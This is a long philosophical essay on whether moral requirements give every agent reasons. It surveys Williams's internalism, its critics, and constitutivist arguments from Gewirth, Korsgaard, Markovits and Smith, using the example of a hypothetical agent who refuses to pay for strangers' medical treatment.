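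Foot later changed her mind (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philippa Foot*, 2018). In *Does Moral Subjectivism Rest on a Mistake?*, quoted in the online discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she explained that she had taken for granted "a more or less Humean theory of reasons for action". In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that people can be good or defective as human beings, much as an oak with shallow roots is defective as an oak. She now thought that reasoning well, for a human being, includes recognising moral reasons, just as it includes looking after one's own future. On this view, a human who rejected morality would have a defect of practical reason, though it is less clear what Foot should say about a member of another species who rejected it.

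### Williams's argument

Foot had assumed that reasons depend on desires, and Williams tried to show that they do. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1979) begins with the simplest internalism, on which people have a reason to do whatever would serve their desires. He corrects it with the case of Sam, who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in his glass for gin. Williams denies that this desire gives Sam a reason to drink what is in the glass. So a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think that the act would satisfy it. People can also have reasons they don't know about, because they may not know facts that would move them.

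Williams calls everything that can motivate a person that person's "subjective motivational set", or S. It includes desires in the ordinary sense, loyalties, emotional responses, long-term projects and dispositions to value things, none of which has to be selfish. On his view, deliberation includes finding the means to an end, but also working out how to fit several aims into one week, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and settling what would make for an entertaining evening. Imagination can also create or destroy desires. If the refuser vividly imagined life on a hospital ward, it might want to pay for the treatment, or lose interest in the holiday.

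Some people seem not to want what they need. A man may persistently deny any interest in his health, yet we still say that he has a reason to take his medicine. Williams thinks we usually say this because we suspect that at some level he must want to be well. If the man really did not want to be well, had no false beliefs, and could not come to want it by deliberating, Williams would say that he has no reason to take the medicine.

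His opponents believe in external reasons, which people have whatever their motives. Williams's example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Suppose that no deliberation from his existing motives could lead him to enlist, and that his family nevertheless insist that he has a reason to. The argument against them has roughly six steps:

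1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain his action.
2. Only something that motivates Owen can explain his intentional actions.
3. An external reason would exist even while Owen had no motive to enlist, so it could not explain his enlisting by itself. His believing that he had the reason could explain it, because someone who believes that family honour is a reason to enlist already has some motive to do so.
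4. Once Owen believes this, however, he has an internal reason. A defender of external reasons therefore has to say what he would be coming to believe about himself before he had the motive.
5. It isn't enough for a rousing speech to give him the belief and the motive. He must acquire them by considering the matter correctly. The claim that he has an external reason therefore implies that rational deliberation would motivate him to enlist, whatever his motives were at the start.
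6. Rational deliberation has to start from existing motives. If Owen could reach the new motive from them, his reason would be internal. If he couldn't, the claim in step 5 is false.

One might object that every rational agent has a general desire to do whatever it has reason to do, so merely believing there is a reason to enlist would activate that desire. Williams replies that assuming this desire still does not explain what Owen believes when he believes there is a reason to enlist.

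Williams also gives a shorter argument near the end of the paper. We can call a callous person cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, or say that things would be better if they changed. Someone who insists that the person has an external reason to change seems to want to add that the person is irrational. Williams calls this suggestion "bluff". He thinks that a thoroughly selfish person's fault is not usually irrationality.

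Williams sees no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, so there may be no definite answer to whether the refuser has a reason to give. Moral critics who say it has one may be making what Williams calls an optimistic internal claim, hoping that the refuser would care if it thought harder.

Philosophers often give a simpler version of Williams's argument, in which reasons must be able to motivate and external reasons cannot. Finlay's *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* (2009) distinguishes several versions of this reading and argues that it misunderstands Williams's paper. The simple version is easier to attack, since Williams allows in step 3 that believing in an external reason could motivate Owen.

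### Other support for internalism

One can also argue for reasons internalism from examples. Lord and Plunkett (2017), in *Reasons internalism*, discuss Mark Schroeder's case in which Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley hates it. The fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go, but not for Bradley. Their different desires seem to explain this, and if desires explain some reasons, a simple theory would say that they explain all reasons. Such a theory would also make it easier to understand how people know what reasons they have, because they can often find out what they want and what would satisfy that desire.

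Examples can also count against internalism. Most people think that anyone who can easily help a person in serious need has a reason to do so, and that wanting to spend your life counting blades of grass does not give you a reason to do it. Lord and Plunkett list several ways in which such judgements could mislead. We may mistake a very weak reason for no reason at all. We may judge that refusing to help would be cruel and confuse this with judging that the person has a reason to help. We may also picture an ordinary person, who would care after some thought, instead of the agent the example describes. This last mistake is especially likely with the refuser, since few people have met anyone whom no amount of reflection could move.

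### The replies from Korsgaard and Worsnip

Step 6 is the crux of Williams's longer argument. In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Korsgaard (1986) distinguishes content scepticism, the doubt that reason alone tells anyone what to do, from motivational scepticism, the doubt that reason alone could move anyone to do it. She argues that motivational scepticism always presupposes content scepticism, so Hume and Williams cannot use facts about motivation alone to show that reason has no authority over our ends.

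Suppose, for example, that a principle of reason requires everyone to give some weight to other people's suffering. A fully rational agent would then do so, because being rational includes following principles of reason. If the refuser remained unmoved, we should conclude that it is not fully rational. People already reason this way about means and ends. A patient who wants to live may be too frightened of needles to accept an injection that she knows will save her, but nobody concludes from this that she has no reason to accept it. So Williams needs a separate argument that no principle of reason could require an agent to acquire a wholly new concern.

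This reply leaves open whether any such principle exists. Williams puts the burden of proof on those who say one does. In 1986 Korsgaard aimed only to show that the motivational argument cannot rule one out. She later argued that valuing anything at all commits an agent to valuing humanity. If that is right, every agent could reach a moral motive from the motives it already has, and its reason to be moral would be internal.

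Worsnip accuses both Foot and Williams of equivocating between structural irrationality, which is incoherence, and substantive irrationality, which is failing to respond to reasons. On his reconstruction, Foot argues that if moral requirements gave everyone reasons, it would be irrational to violate them, but it isn't necessarily irrational to violate them, so they don't give everyone reasons. The first premise is plausible only if "irrational" means failing to respond to reasons. But Foot supports the second premise by pointing out that immoral people need not defeat their own purposes, which shows only that they need not be incoherent. The "bluff" argument has the same fault, because a selfish man might be coherent and still ignore reasons he has.

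Williams's longer argument relies on rational deliberation, a notion in which Worsnip finds the same ambiguity. If deliberating rationally means making one's attitudes coherent, defenders of external reasons should reject step 5, since they never claimed that coherence alone would lead Owen to recognise every reason he has. If it means responding correctly to reasons, they should reject step 6, because recognising a reason could itself produce a new motive. Ruling out that possibility assumes that there are no external reasons.

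Worsnip also argues from the case of Ben, the conscientious meat-eater. It seems as natural to deny that Ben is irrational as to deny that an amoralist is. But if eating meat is wrong, even an internalist should say that Ben has a reason not to eat it, because he wants to avoid doing wrong. The feeling that he isn't irrational therefore cannot be a sign that he lacks a reason. More likely, it is a sign that his attitudes are coherent. The same may be true of the feeling that the refuser isn't irrational.

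The equivocation charge seems correct as a criticism of these arguments. Williams later conceded to Scanlon that someone who believes in external reasons can call an agent who ignores them unreasonable rather than irrational. But the charge does not show that external reasons exist, and Worsnip says he cannot fully defend the claim that they do. Foot's comparison also remains a challenge, because if etiquette gives no reasons to people who don't care about it, defenders of external reasons have to explain why morality does.

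### Manne's ideal advisor

Kate Manne defended internalism in 2014 without claiming that immoral people are rational. She began with the practice of reasoning with someone about what to do. P. F. Strawson had contrasted treating people as participants in a relationship with treating them as something to manage or control. Manne thinks that giving someone reasons is part of treating them as a participant, and that we stop treating them this way when we keep urging them to do what they would not want to do even after the best possible discussion.

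Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, summarises Manne's argument. Manne imagines an "ideal advisor", a human being who has all the relevant information and reasons as well as any human could. The advisor is also virtuous, wise, well disposed towards the person and as good as possible at getting through to them morally. Manne holds that a reason for someone to act is a consideration that this advisor could aptly cite in favour of acting. The advisor could aptly cite it only if the person would end the conversation at least somewhat motivated to act, so a person has a reason to act only if the conversation would leave them so motivated.

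Manne applies this to a callous husband who beats his wife. If even the ideal advisor could not make him care, he may have no reason to stop. She finds this conclusion sad, but it does not excuse him, and others can still condemn him and protect his wife. In her earlier doctoral thesis, *Not by Reasons Alone* (2011), Manne argued that objective values ground reasons and that an agent's desires can veto those reasons. The veto changes what the husband has reason to do without changing how bad the beating is for his wife. This view was part of a larger argument that ethics should not treat reasons as its only basic concept.

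Hyun offers two counterexamples. Ms Introvert is lonely and would benefit from calling an old friend, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks. After talking to an ideal advisor, she would not want to call anyone. Mrs Prideful is hungry, but becomes too depressed to eat whenever she meets somebody far more rational, as the advisor would be. Ms Introvert obviously has a reason to call her friend, and Mrs Prideful obviously has a reason to eat, though neither would want to after the conversation. Manne suggests dividing conversations into shorter stages to avoid some problems of this kind, but Hyun can stipulate that even the first few words would exhaust Ms Introvert.

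The counterexamples refute the test as stated, but they don't settle whether the callous husband has a reason to stop. Ms Introvert loses her motive because talking tires her, not because she has considered her loneliness and doesn't mind it. The husband has considered his wife's suffering and doesn't care. A revised test could ignore the side effects of conversation and still deny that he has a reason. Hyun raises a more general objection. Manne explains reasons in terms of reasoning with people, but one could instead explain reasoning with people as helping them recognise reasons they already have. An advisor might then fail to persuade the husband and still be right about his reasons. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero also finds that arguments from the practice of reasoning with others don't sufficiently support internalism.

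### Refusal as evidence against a theory

Indifference to a theory is usually no evidence that it is false. But it can become evidence when philosophers combine reasons internalism with Authority, the weakest version of moral rationalism. Applied to the refuser, the argument is:

1. If morality requires the refuser to give its money away, the refuser has a reason to give it away.
2. The refuser has a reason to give it away only if sound deliberation from its existing motives could move it to do so.
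3. No sound deliberation from its existing motives could move it to do so.
4. So morality does not require the refuser to give its money away.

Act utilitarianism implies that morality does require this, so if the argument is sound, act utilitarianism is false. An agent that accepted the first two premises and knew that the third was true of itself could therefore name a flaw in the theory after all. The agent need not be real, because act utilitarianism is a claim about every possible agent, and one possible agent that no deliberation could motivate to do this would be enough to refute it.

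This view gives no one a reason to prefer a rival universal theory. We can equally imagine an agent that no deliberation could stop from breaking promises or torturing people, so the argument would also count against Ross's duties, Kantian ethics and the ordinary prohibition on torture. Wilson (2016) argues in *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy* that Williams's denial of external reasons is the key to his criticism of moral theory and moral theorists in general.

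The third premise is also hard to establish about any real agent. An agent's present indifference does not prove it, and neither does a failed attempt at persuasion, since better information or a more vivid imagination might still change the agent's mind. The argument works best when we stipulate that no deliberation could do so.

#### Harman's restriction on moral judgements

Gilbert Harman accepts that morality does not bind an agent that has no motive to follow it. His *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) describes intelligent beings from outer space who have no concern for human life. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to attack us, or that it would be wrong of them to do so, though we could still call them dreadful enemies and try to destroy them. He restricts his claim to "inner judgements", which are judgements that someone ought to act in a certain way or that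 it was wrong of them to act as they did. He thinks that when we make such a judgement, we assume that the agent has reasons to comply and that those reasons come from motives the agent shares with us.

A relativist in Harman's (1978) sense thinks that an ultimate demand can apply to one agent and not to another. A demand is ultimate when no further demand explains why it applies to the agent. In Harman's example, Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France. This difference doesn't establish relativism, because a single principle about following local law could explain both duties. An act utilitarian who followed Harman would have to present the principle of utility as a demand only on those who share the relevant concerns.

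People's reactions to the case are less predictable than one might expect from the argument. In a later discussion of how to test for relativism, Harman describes asking students about invulnerable Martians who do not care about humans and have no reason not to harm them. Some students say it would not be wrong for the Martians to harm people, which he treats as evidence that these students are intuitive relativists. Someone who says it would be wrong must think either that the Martians have a reason that the description leaves out, or that an act can be wrong for those who have no reason to avoid it.

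#### Joyce's error theory

Richard Joyce draws a more general conclusion in *The Myth of Morality* (2001). He thinks that when people call an act morally wrong, they partly mean that everyone has a reason not to do it, whatever they want. On his view there are no such reasons, so nothing is morally wrong or required. He compares moral claims to claims about *tapu*, a Polynesian concept of forbidden acts that involves a kind of uncleanness. If nothing is unclean in that way, nothing is *tapu*, even though some acts people call *tapu* may be harmful.

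If Joyce is right, act utilitarianism is false even about people who care deeply about strangers, because they have a reason that depends on their concerns rather than a moral requirement. He also thinks it might be useful to keep talking as though moral claims were true, since this could strengthen people's resolve. Harman can avoid concluding that moral claims are all false because he denies that an "ought" must apply to everyone. They therefore disagree partly about what moral language means, and partly about how much of that meaning one can give up while still talking about morality.

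#### Foot's separation of requirements from reasons

Foot (1972) would reject the first premise. She could say that the space-travellers' attack is wrong even though they have no reason to call it off, just as a rude reply can breach etiquette even when its writer has no reason to be polite. A universal moral theory could then be true, and the refuser's indifference would not be evidence for or against it. The drawback is that moral requirements would no longer provide reasons by themselves, so there may be no answer for some people who ask "Why should I do what is right?"

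#### Schroeder's claim that any desires will do

In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder argues that reasons can depend on desires without exempting anyone from morality. Roughly, he holds that a fact is a reason for an agent to act if it helps explain why acting would promote something the agent desires. An act promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than doing nothing would. The desire is a condition for having the reason, not part of the reason. For example, if Ronnie loves dancing, his reason to go to a party is that there will be dancing there, and he need not think about his love of dancing.

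Schroeder suggests that almost any desire could support moral reasons in this way. If helping strangers promotes different desires in different ways, agents who want quite different things could all have a reason to help. Changing an agent's desires would then not remove the reason, because the new desires would support it too. Schroeder would therefore reject the third premise about the refuser, provided that the refuser could recognise by sound deliberation how giving would promote what it wants.

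It is doubtful whether Schroeder's argument works for every possible agent. Suppose the refuser wants only to spend tonight alone on a beach, and giving away its money would make that impossible. A defender of Schroeder has to find some other desire that giving would promote, or some indirect way in which giving helps. Sharon Street, by contrast, accepts that an ideally coherent agent with monstrous values might have no reason to be moral. Critics also object that even if helping a stranger would promote the refuser's desires, this seems to be the wrong explanation of its reason to help. Schroeder can answer that the reason itself is still the stranger's need.

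Such a loose connection between acts and desires also means that people have a great many reasons. Schroeder accepts that if your car contains your recommended daily amount of iron, you have a reason to eat it. He thinks this sounds absurd only because the reason has almost no weight. But moral reasons need to have more weight than that. Lord and Plunkett distinguish the claim that moral reasons always provide some normative reason from the claim that the reasons they provide sometimes have significant weight. To support the second claim, Schroeder argues that a reason's weight depends on how much weight there is reason to give it in deliberation, not on how strong the desire is or how well the act promotes it. If this part of his theory fails, the refuser could have a reason to pay for the strangers' treatment and still have a far better reason to go on holiday.

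## The view that rejecting morality is incoherent

Schroeder looked for moral reasons in whatever agents happen to want, whereas philosophers in Kant's tradition look for them in something that no agent can do without. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Moral Problem and Nozick's Theory of Value* (2021) gives the general form of their arguments. On this view, every agent is committed to something, perhaps simply because it acts, and that commits it to doing what is right. An agent that refuses to do so therefore contradicts itself.

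If an argument of this form worked, a critic could show that the refuser is structurally irrational without first persuading it that there are external reasons. The argument would apply even if the refuser did not care about the strangers at all, as long as it had acted for some purpose, such as booking a holiday. Alan Gewirth, Christine Korsgaard, Julia Markovits and Michael Smith have tried to construct such an argument.

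### Gewirth's argument from action

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth began with what agents must think about themselves whenever they act on purpose. In the refuser's voice, his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. I am acting for a purpose, which is to have a holiday.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth acting for.
3. I could not successfully pursue this purpose, or any other, without freedom and well-being (which includes life, health and the other general conditions of successful action). So I must have freedom and well-being.
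4. I therefore have a right to them, and other people ought not to take them from me.
5. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent with purposes therefore has the same right, and I ought to respect it.

Gewirth called the resulting principle the Principle of Generic Consistency. He thought these rights include a right to help when someone's basic well-being is at stake and the helper would lose nothing comparable. If the strangers are seriously ill, the refuser may therefore owe them their treatment.

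The last two steps are harder to reject than they look. Suppose the refuser claims that it has the right only because it is exceptionally intelligent. Gewirth would reply that if it were less intelligent, it would still have purposes and need freedom and well-being to pursue them, so by steps 1 to 4 it would still claim the right. The right therefore cannot depend on its intelligence.

The argument depends on step 4, which moves from needing something to having a right to it. A burglar needs the owners of the house to stay asleep, but he doesn't have to think they have a duty to. Alasdair MacIntyre added in *After Virtue* (1981) that claims to rights make sense only in a society with rules that establish those rights, and that not every society has had such rules.

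Gewirth's defence is that denying the right leads to a contradiction. If the refuser says that it has no right to freedom and well-being, it must accept that others may take them away, which contradicts its earlier claim that it must have them.

Bernard Williams replied in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that someone who claims no right need not give other people permission to interfere with him either, because he can decline to lay down any rules for them. The refuser can want to keep its freedom, fight anyone who threatens it, and expect everyone else to do the same. When it says in step 3 that it "must" have freedom, it is saying what its purposes require. This becomes a demand on other people only if the refuser thinks its needs give them reasons to act, and an amoralist need not think so. Step 3 implies nothing about other people except that they need their own freedom and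 well-being, which the refuser can accept without changing its plans.

Deryck Beyleveld later defended Gewirth's argument at book length, but Williams's reply still seems right. Step 4 works for people who already think their needs give them claims on others, as most people do, but Gewirth needed it to work for everyone.

### Korsgaard's argument from humanity

Korsgaard's reply to Williams left open whether any principle of reason requires moral concern. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argued that one does. By "humanity" she means the capacity to step back from one's desires and decide which of them to act on, so a sufficiently reflective alien would have humanity too. Her argument can be set out like this:

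1. A reflective agent can ask whether a desire gives it a reason to act, and it acts on the desire only if it decides that it does.
2. It decides this by relying on descriptions under which it values itself, such as being a parent, a friend or a doctor. Korsgaard calls these practical identities.
3. It could give up any one of these identities, but it needs some, because without them it would have no reasons to do anything.
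4. It has this need because it is a reflective being, not because it is a parent or a doctor. So if it treats any of its identities as a source of reasons, it must also value its own humanity.
5. Reasons are public. If my humanity gives me reasons, it gives you reasons too, and yours gives reasons to me.
6. Anyone who values anything must therefore value everyone's humanity.

One can doubt step 4, because a thing that gives value to other things need not have value itself. A rare stamp may be valuable only because collectors want it, but this doesn't show that the collectors are valuable. Korsgaard could answer that she is describing how things look to the agent, and that an agent who saw no value in itself would have no reason to take its own desires seriously. Yet a man who despises himself may still love his daughter and see good reason to look after her.

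Even if step 4 is correct, it shows only that the refuser must value itself. The argument then depends on step 5, which an egoist will deny. He thinks that his humanity gives reasons only to him and that yours gives reasons only to you. Korsgaard compares this idea to that of a private language, which only one person could understand. Ludwig Wittgenstein had argued that there could be no such language, and she thinks that reasons, like meanings, are shared. For example, when a student asks to see a teacher who has to go home, they look for a time that suits both, and neither treats the other's reasons as mere facts about the other's psychology.

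But people can understand a reason without having it themselves. A chess player can see why her opponent has reason to move his bishop and still hope that he doesn't. The teacher and student share their reasons because they are already trying to arrange a meeting. The refuser can understand why the strangers have reason to want their treatment, yet deny that it has any reason to pay for that treatment.

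The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a related objection in a commentary published with Korsgaard's lectures. He imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and cares nothing for ordinary morality. If practical identities are the source of obligations, the Mafioso seems to be as bound to his code as a decent person is to hers. Korsgaard accepted that the code gives him real obligations, but she thought he also has a deeper obligation to give it up, which he would discover if he reflected for long enough. Her claim that he would discover it depends on steps 4 and 5, so her reply cannot persuade anyone who doubts those steps.

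### Markovits and the chain from flossing

In *Moral Reason* (2014), Markovits accepts a form of reasons internalism. As Worsnip describes her view, people have reason to do whatever serves the ends they would have once they had removed any incoherence from their existing ones. She hopes to show that everyone's ends, made coherent in this way, would include humanity. Just as it is incoherent to have an end and not value the means to it, she thinks, it is incoherent to value a means and not value the more fundamental end that it serves. She illustrates the idea with someone who values regular flossing:

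1. It is incoherent to value flossing and not value good dental health.
2. It is incoherent to value good dental health and not value avoiding pain or living longer.
3. It is incoherent to value avoiding pain or living longer and not value oneself.
4. It is incoherent to value oneself and not value humanity.
5. A similar chain begins from any other end, and every agent has some end.
6. So every agent that does not value humanity is incoherent.

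Valuing humanity, in this sense, means respecting people and not treating them as mere means, rather than trying to produce more of them. The refuser might value the holiday because it values rest, rest because it values its own enjoyment, and its enjoyment because it values itself. The chain would then run from valuing itself to valuing everybody.

If Kant was right that all immoral acts frustrate the end of humanity, Markovits can argue that anyone who acts immorally either frustrates an end she has or lacks an end that coherence requires. Worsnip notes that someone who values humanity might treat another person as a mere means without realising it, and so act immorally without being incoherent. But he sets this problem aside, because the argument would still be impressive if it covered only people who know what they are doing.

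The whole chain depends on the principle about more fundamental ends, and Worsnip argues that this principle is not about coherence. We should be able to see that someone's attitudes are incoherent without judging which of them have good reasons behind them, as in the earlier case of conflicting beliefs about taxes. Valuing flossing without valuing healthy teeth, however, seems wrong only because we can think of no good reason to floss except healthy teeth. Someone who valued flossing for its own sake would have an odd view about what is worth doing, but her attitudes would not clash.

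A combination of attitudes can also be bad without being incoherent. It may be fine to plan to propose marriage tonight, and fine to plan to watch a gory horror film with one's partner tonight, but a terrible idea to do both. Worsnip points out that someone who intends to do both, and thinks the evening will be wonderful, is mistaken about what there is reason to do but is not incoherent.

Markovits could restrict the principle to the agent's own purposes. It probably is incoherent to floss for the sake of healthy teeth and not value healthy teeth. But then the principle only requires people to value what they are pursuing, which for the refuser may be two weeks of sunshine. Nothing guarantees that every chain of purposes ends with humanity. She could also use a broader notion of incoherence that includes judgements about good reasons. Worsnip thinks this would defeat her purpose. She wanted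 a standard that people could accept even if they disagreed about what reasons there are, so that it could settle their disagreement. The refuser could reject her judgements about good reasons as easily as it rejects act utilitarianism.

Worsnip expects his objection to apply to Korsgaard as well. If she said that only humanity could justify our other ends, she too would be making a claim about good reasons, and an agent could deny that claim without incoherence.

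### What fully rational agents would want

Smith did not start from any particular end. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he started from what people mean when they talk about reasons. His argument is roughly this:

1. An agent has a normative reason to do something in certain circumstances if and only if it would want to do that thing in those circumstances if it were fully rational. A fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs, has no relevant false ones, and deliberates correctly.
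2. When people disagree about what there is reason to do, they are talking about the same thing. They do not mean "reason for me" and "reason for you".
3. So claims about reasons can be true only if all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances.
4. All fully rational agents would want the same things done.
5. What is right is what they would all want done.
6. So anyone who has no desire to do what is right lacks a desire that they would have if they were fully rational.

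Humeans reject step 4. They can agree that full information and careful deliberation would change what people want, but they see no reason why everyone should end up wanting the same things. Smith hoped that moral argument would continue to produce agreement, as it sometimes has, but he did not claim to have proved that people's desires would converge. He accepted that without such convergence there would be no moral facts.

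In *Moral requirements are still not rational requirements*, Noordhof (1999) argues that many different sets of desires may be compatible with full rationality. Smith had objected to this kind of view because he thought that if reasons depended on the desires people started with, those reasons would be arbitrary, and people with different desires would be talking past each other. Noordhof answers that human beings have a common subject because biology and upbringing have given them many of the same desires. He also sees nothing arbitrary in working out what a person has reason to do, given their desires and the facts.

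Smith and Noordhof also disagree about how to describe ordinary differences in taste. If you like wine and I like beer, you have a reason to go to the wine bar and I don't. Smith said this is consistent with convergence, because our preferences are part of our circumstances, and anyone who preferred wine would have the same reason to go. Noordhof objects that this makes the claim trivial, because if desires count as circumstances, even Hume could agree that agents in the same circumstances have the same reasons. The refuser's preference for the beach would then put it in different circumstances from a generous person, and every fully rational agent could approve of its going on holiday.

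A refuser might, however, believe that it would want to give the money away if it were fully rational. Lyons (2015), in *Smith's Incoherence Argument for Moral Rationalism*, discusses whether it would then be incoherent not to want to. Russ Shafer-Landau thinks this need not be incoherent, because lacking a desire does not contradict any belief, and the refuser may be wrong about what its fully rational self would want. Smith replies by comparing three people who all believe that their fully rational selves would want to do something. The first wants to do it, the second doesn't care, and the third is averse to it. He thinks the first person's attitudes fit together better than the other two's, whether or not the belief is true.

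This seems plausible, though Lyons doesn't think Smith has demonstrated any incoherence. In any case, it applies only to a refuser that has this belief. If the refuser thinks its fully rational self would also be on the beach, its attitudes are coherent, and a critic has to return to step 4 to show that it is wrong.

### Help, but do not interfere

Smith later tried to say what all ideal agents would want, and why. This argument is a form of constitutivism, the view that certain norms bind every agent because following them is part of what it is to be an agent. A constitutivist might say, by analogy, that anyone who plays chess must follow the rules of chess because otherwise they would not be playing it. The fullest version is in Smith's *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, a lecture from 2018:

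1. An agent is something that can find out what the world is like and can satisfy its desires.
2. An ideal agent does both as well as possible. It also does them robustly, which means that its success doesn't depend on its happening to have certain desires or on the world's happening to be a certain way.
3. Some desires would get in the way. An agent that wanted to believe that grass is red could not satisfy this desire and also know the colour of grass. So an ideal agent must have a stronger desire not to interfere with its own knowledge.
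4. An agent can also deceive or thwart its later self, or let its abilities decay. So an ideal agent must want to maintain its abilities and not to interfere with its future use of them.
5. Other agents can help or thwart it in much the same way as its earlier self can. So ideal agents must want to help every agent to have these abilities, and not to interfere with any agent's use of them.
6. Agents have reason to do what their ideal counterparts would want them to do. So every agent has a reason to help others and a reason not to interfere with them.

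In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) adds that the Humean view contradicts itself. Humeans think that an ideal agent could have any basic desires. But they also explain reasons in terms of what agents would want if they were free of ignorance and error, and Smith argues that robust freedom from these faults requires the desires in steps 3 to 5. A Humean can reply that an agent can be free of these faults without being robustly free of them, just as a calculator can get every sum right even if a loose wire could easily have made it go wrong.

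The moral conclusion depends on step 5, which moves from one's later self to other people. Smith asks us to imagine an otherwise ideal agent whose neighbours happen to leave him alone. His success is fragile, because they might easily have wanted to interfere and might have been strong enough to. It would be less fragile if his neighbours were ideal agents too, and wanted to help him. Since each is in the same position, Smith concludes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents and want to help them all. He compares this to Kant's kingdom of ends.

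However, each agent's security depends on what the *others* want. The refuser would be safer if it had generous neighbours, but its own generosity to sick strangers would add little to its safety. Smith could answer that an ideal agent must have ideal neighbours, and that its neighbours cannot be ideal unless it wants to help them. This reply assumes that being an ideal agent depends partly on what one does for others, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

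Even if step 5 is correct, Smith's conclusion is far from act utilitarianism. He thinks everyone also has a third reason, to do whatever they like. It can outweigh the other two, and he says the weights of all three are vague. The refuser would have a non-moral reason to go to the beach and a moral reason to pay for the treatment, since serious illness can prevent people from living as they choose. Smith also rejects the utilitarian idea that people may make friends or enjoy art only when doing so produces the best results. An agent could therefore accept everything he says and still reject act utilitarianism.

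### Hare's argument for utilitarianism

R. M. Hare, by contrast, tried to show that consistency leads to utilitarianism. He thought that moral judgements are universal commands that override everything else. If I say that the refuser ought to give its money away, I am committed to the same command in every relevantly similar case, including those in which I have the money or am one of the patients. Hare asked people to imagine being in the position of everyone affected. According to Smith, Hare argued in 1981 that if I know what I would want in another person's position, and how strongly, I must now want just as strongly to have it if I were in that position. I would then have to weigh everyone's preferences as though they were my own, and the only command I could consistently give would be the utilitarian one.

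Hare took this principle to be true by definition. Smith thinks it plainly isn't, and apparent counterexamples are easy to find. For example, I may know that I would desperately want heroin if I were addicted, and still want nobody to give me any if that happened.

Hare's argument also does not apply to people who make no moral judgements. Hare called them amoralists and accepted that they were not irrational. So if the refuser disbelieves act utilitarianism and every other moral theory, Hare cannot accuse the refuser of inconsistency.

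### Enoch's shmagent

In 2006, David Enoch raised an objection to constitutivism in general. Suppose a constitutivist proves that nothing counts as an agent unless it values humanity. Enoch imagines someone who replies that he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being that lacks whatever is essential to agency but otherwise resembles an agent as closely as possible. Similarly, if someone tells you that you are not really playing chess unless you try to checkmate your opponent, you can say that you are playing "shmess" and ask why you should play chess instead. Enoch concludes that constitutivists need to show that there is a reason to be an agent. But if their argument depends on already having that reason, they have not explained where all reasons come from.

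Constitutivists usually answer that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. People who stop playing chess do something else, and whatever they choose to do is an action. Anyone who asks "Why should I be an agent?" is asking for reasons, and anyone who tries to answer is already deliberating as agents do. You could end your agency by taking a drug, but deciding to take it would itself be an exercise of agency. On this view, nobody can raise the shmagent's objection from outside agency.

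Enoch responds that being unable to stop doing something does not give you a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess all day might have no reason to try to win. A constitutivist can reply that the prisoner's interests outside chess explain why he might not care about winning, whereas nobody has reasons from outside agency. But this reply assumes that all reasons come from agency, which Enoch denies.

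Others think that constitutivists should not have relied on inescapability. In *The Shmagency Question* (2015), Silverstein argues that both sides mistake the source of agency's authority and therefore overestimate the objection. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. Parenthood may be a useful comparison, since a man who had no good reason to become a father can still have excellent reasons to feed his child.

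Paakkunainen's reply seems to answer the objection as Enoch first put it, but constitutivists have a further problem. To show that the refuser is incoherent, they need a single account of agency that both includes the refuser and produces moral requirements. The refuser can compare prices, choose a hotel and get itself to the airport. If agency requires no more than this, the refuser is certainly an agent, but it is hard to see how anything moral follows. If agency requires valuing everyone's humanity, morality follows at once, but the refuser was never an agent in that sense and can still plan a holiday. Smith starts from an undemanding account of agency and tries to reach moral requirements by adding robustness, and steps 2 and 5 are the ones his critics can most easily reject.

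### Nozick's immoral man

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick asked what would happen if one of these arguments succeeded. He imagined a man who steals and kills for his own benefit, or for some cause. Philosophers prove to him that something he accepts commits him to behaving morally. He has to give up behaving immorally, accepting that thing, or being consistent about this matter. The man answers that "if I had to make the choice, I would give up being consistent".

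Philosophical Disquisitions says that Nozick found a missing premise, that the agent is committed to being consistent. Many people are only weakly committed to consistency, and even careful thinkers tolerate some inconsistency. Because we know that we make mistakes, most of us believe that at least one of our beliefs is false, yet we go on holding each of them. The essay also suggests that few wrongdoers would be as relaxed about inconsistency as Nozick's man. They usually persuade themselves that what they did was justified, which they would hardly bother to do if they didn't mind contradicting themselves.

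An immoral person cannot give up consistency altogether. A thief who intends to rob a bank must also intend to go to one, or he will fail. But he has to be inconsistent only about morality, and that might not harm anything he cares about. DeBruin (1995), in *Can One Justify Morality To Fooles?*, cautiously accepts that people cannot opt out of deductive logic. Valid inferences preserve truth, she says, and we can usually explain to people why they should care about truth. But she also argues that a sound inference need not pass on any motivation. Someone could follow Gewirth's proof to the end, agree that all agents have rights, and not be moved to respect them. In her view, Kantians who want to rule this out must show both that everyone has a capacity for moral respect and that everyone must develop it.

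Nozick's example does not show that the immoral man is rational. If an accountant doesn't care that his figures don't add up, they still don't add up. Likewise, a sound proof of incoherence would show that the refuser is irrational even if the refuser didn't care. It would also refute the Humean claim that an agent can reject morality without any failure of reason. The refuser could no longer object that its critics were assuming the reasons it denies, because they would be relying only on its own attitudes.

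On a wide-scope reading of the requirement to be coherent, the refuser could remove the contradiction that such a proof exposes by giving up either of the attitudes that produce it. The proof would force the refuser towards morality only if it could not give up the attitude that conflicts with its refusal. This is why Gewirth and Smith start from things they think no agent can avoid.

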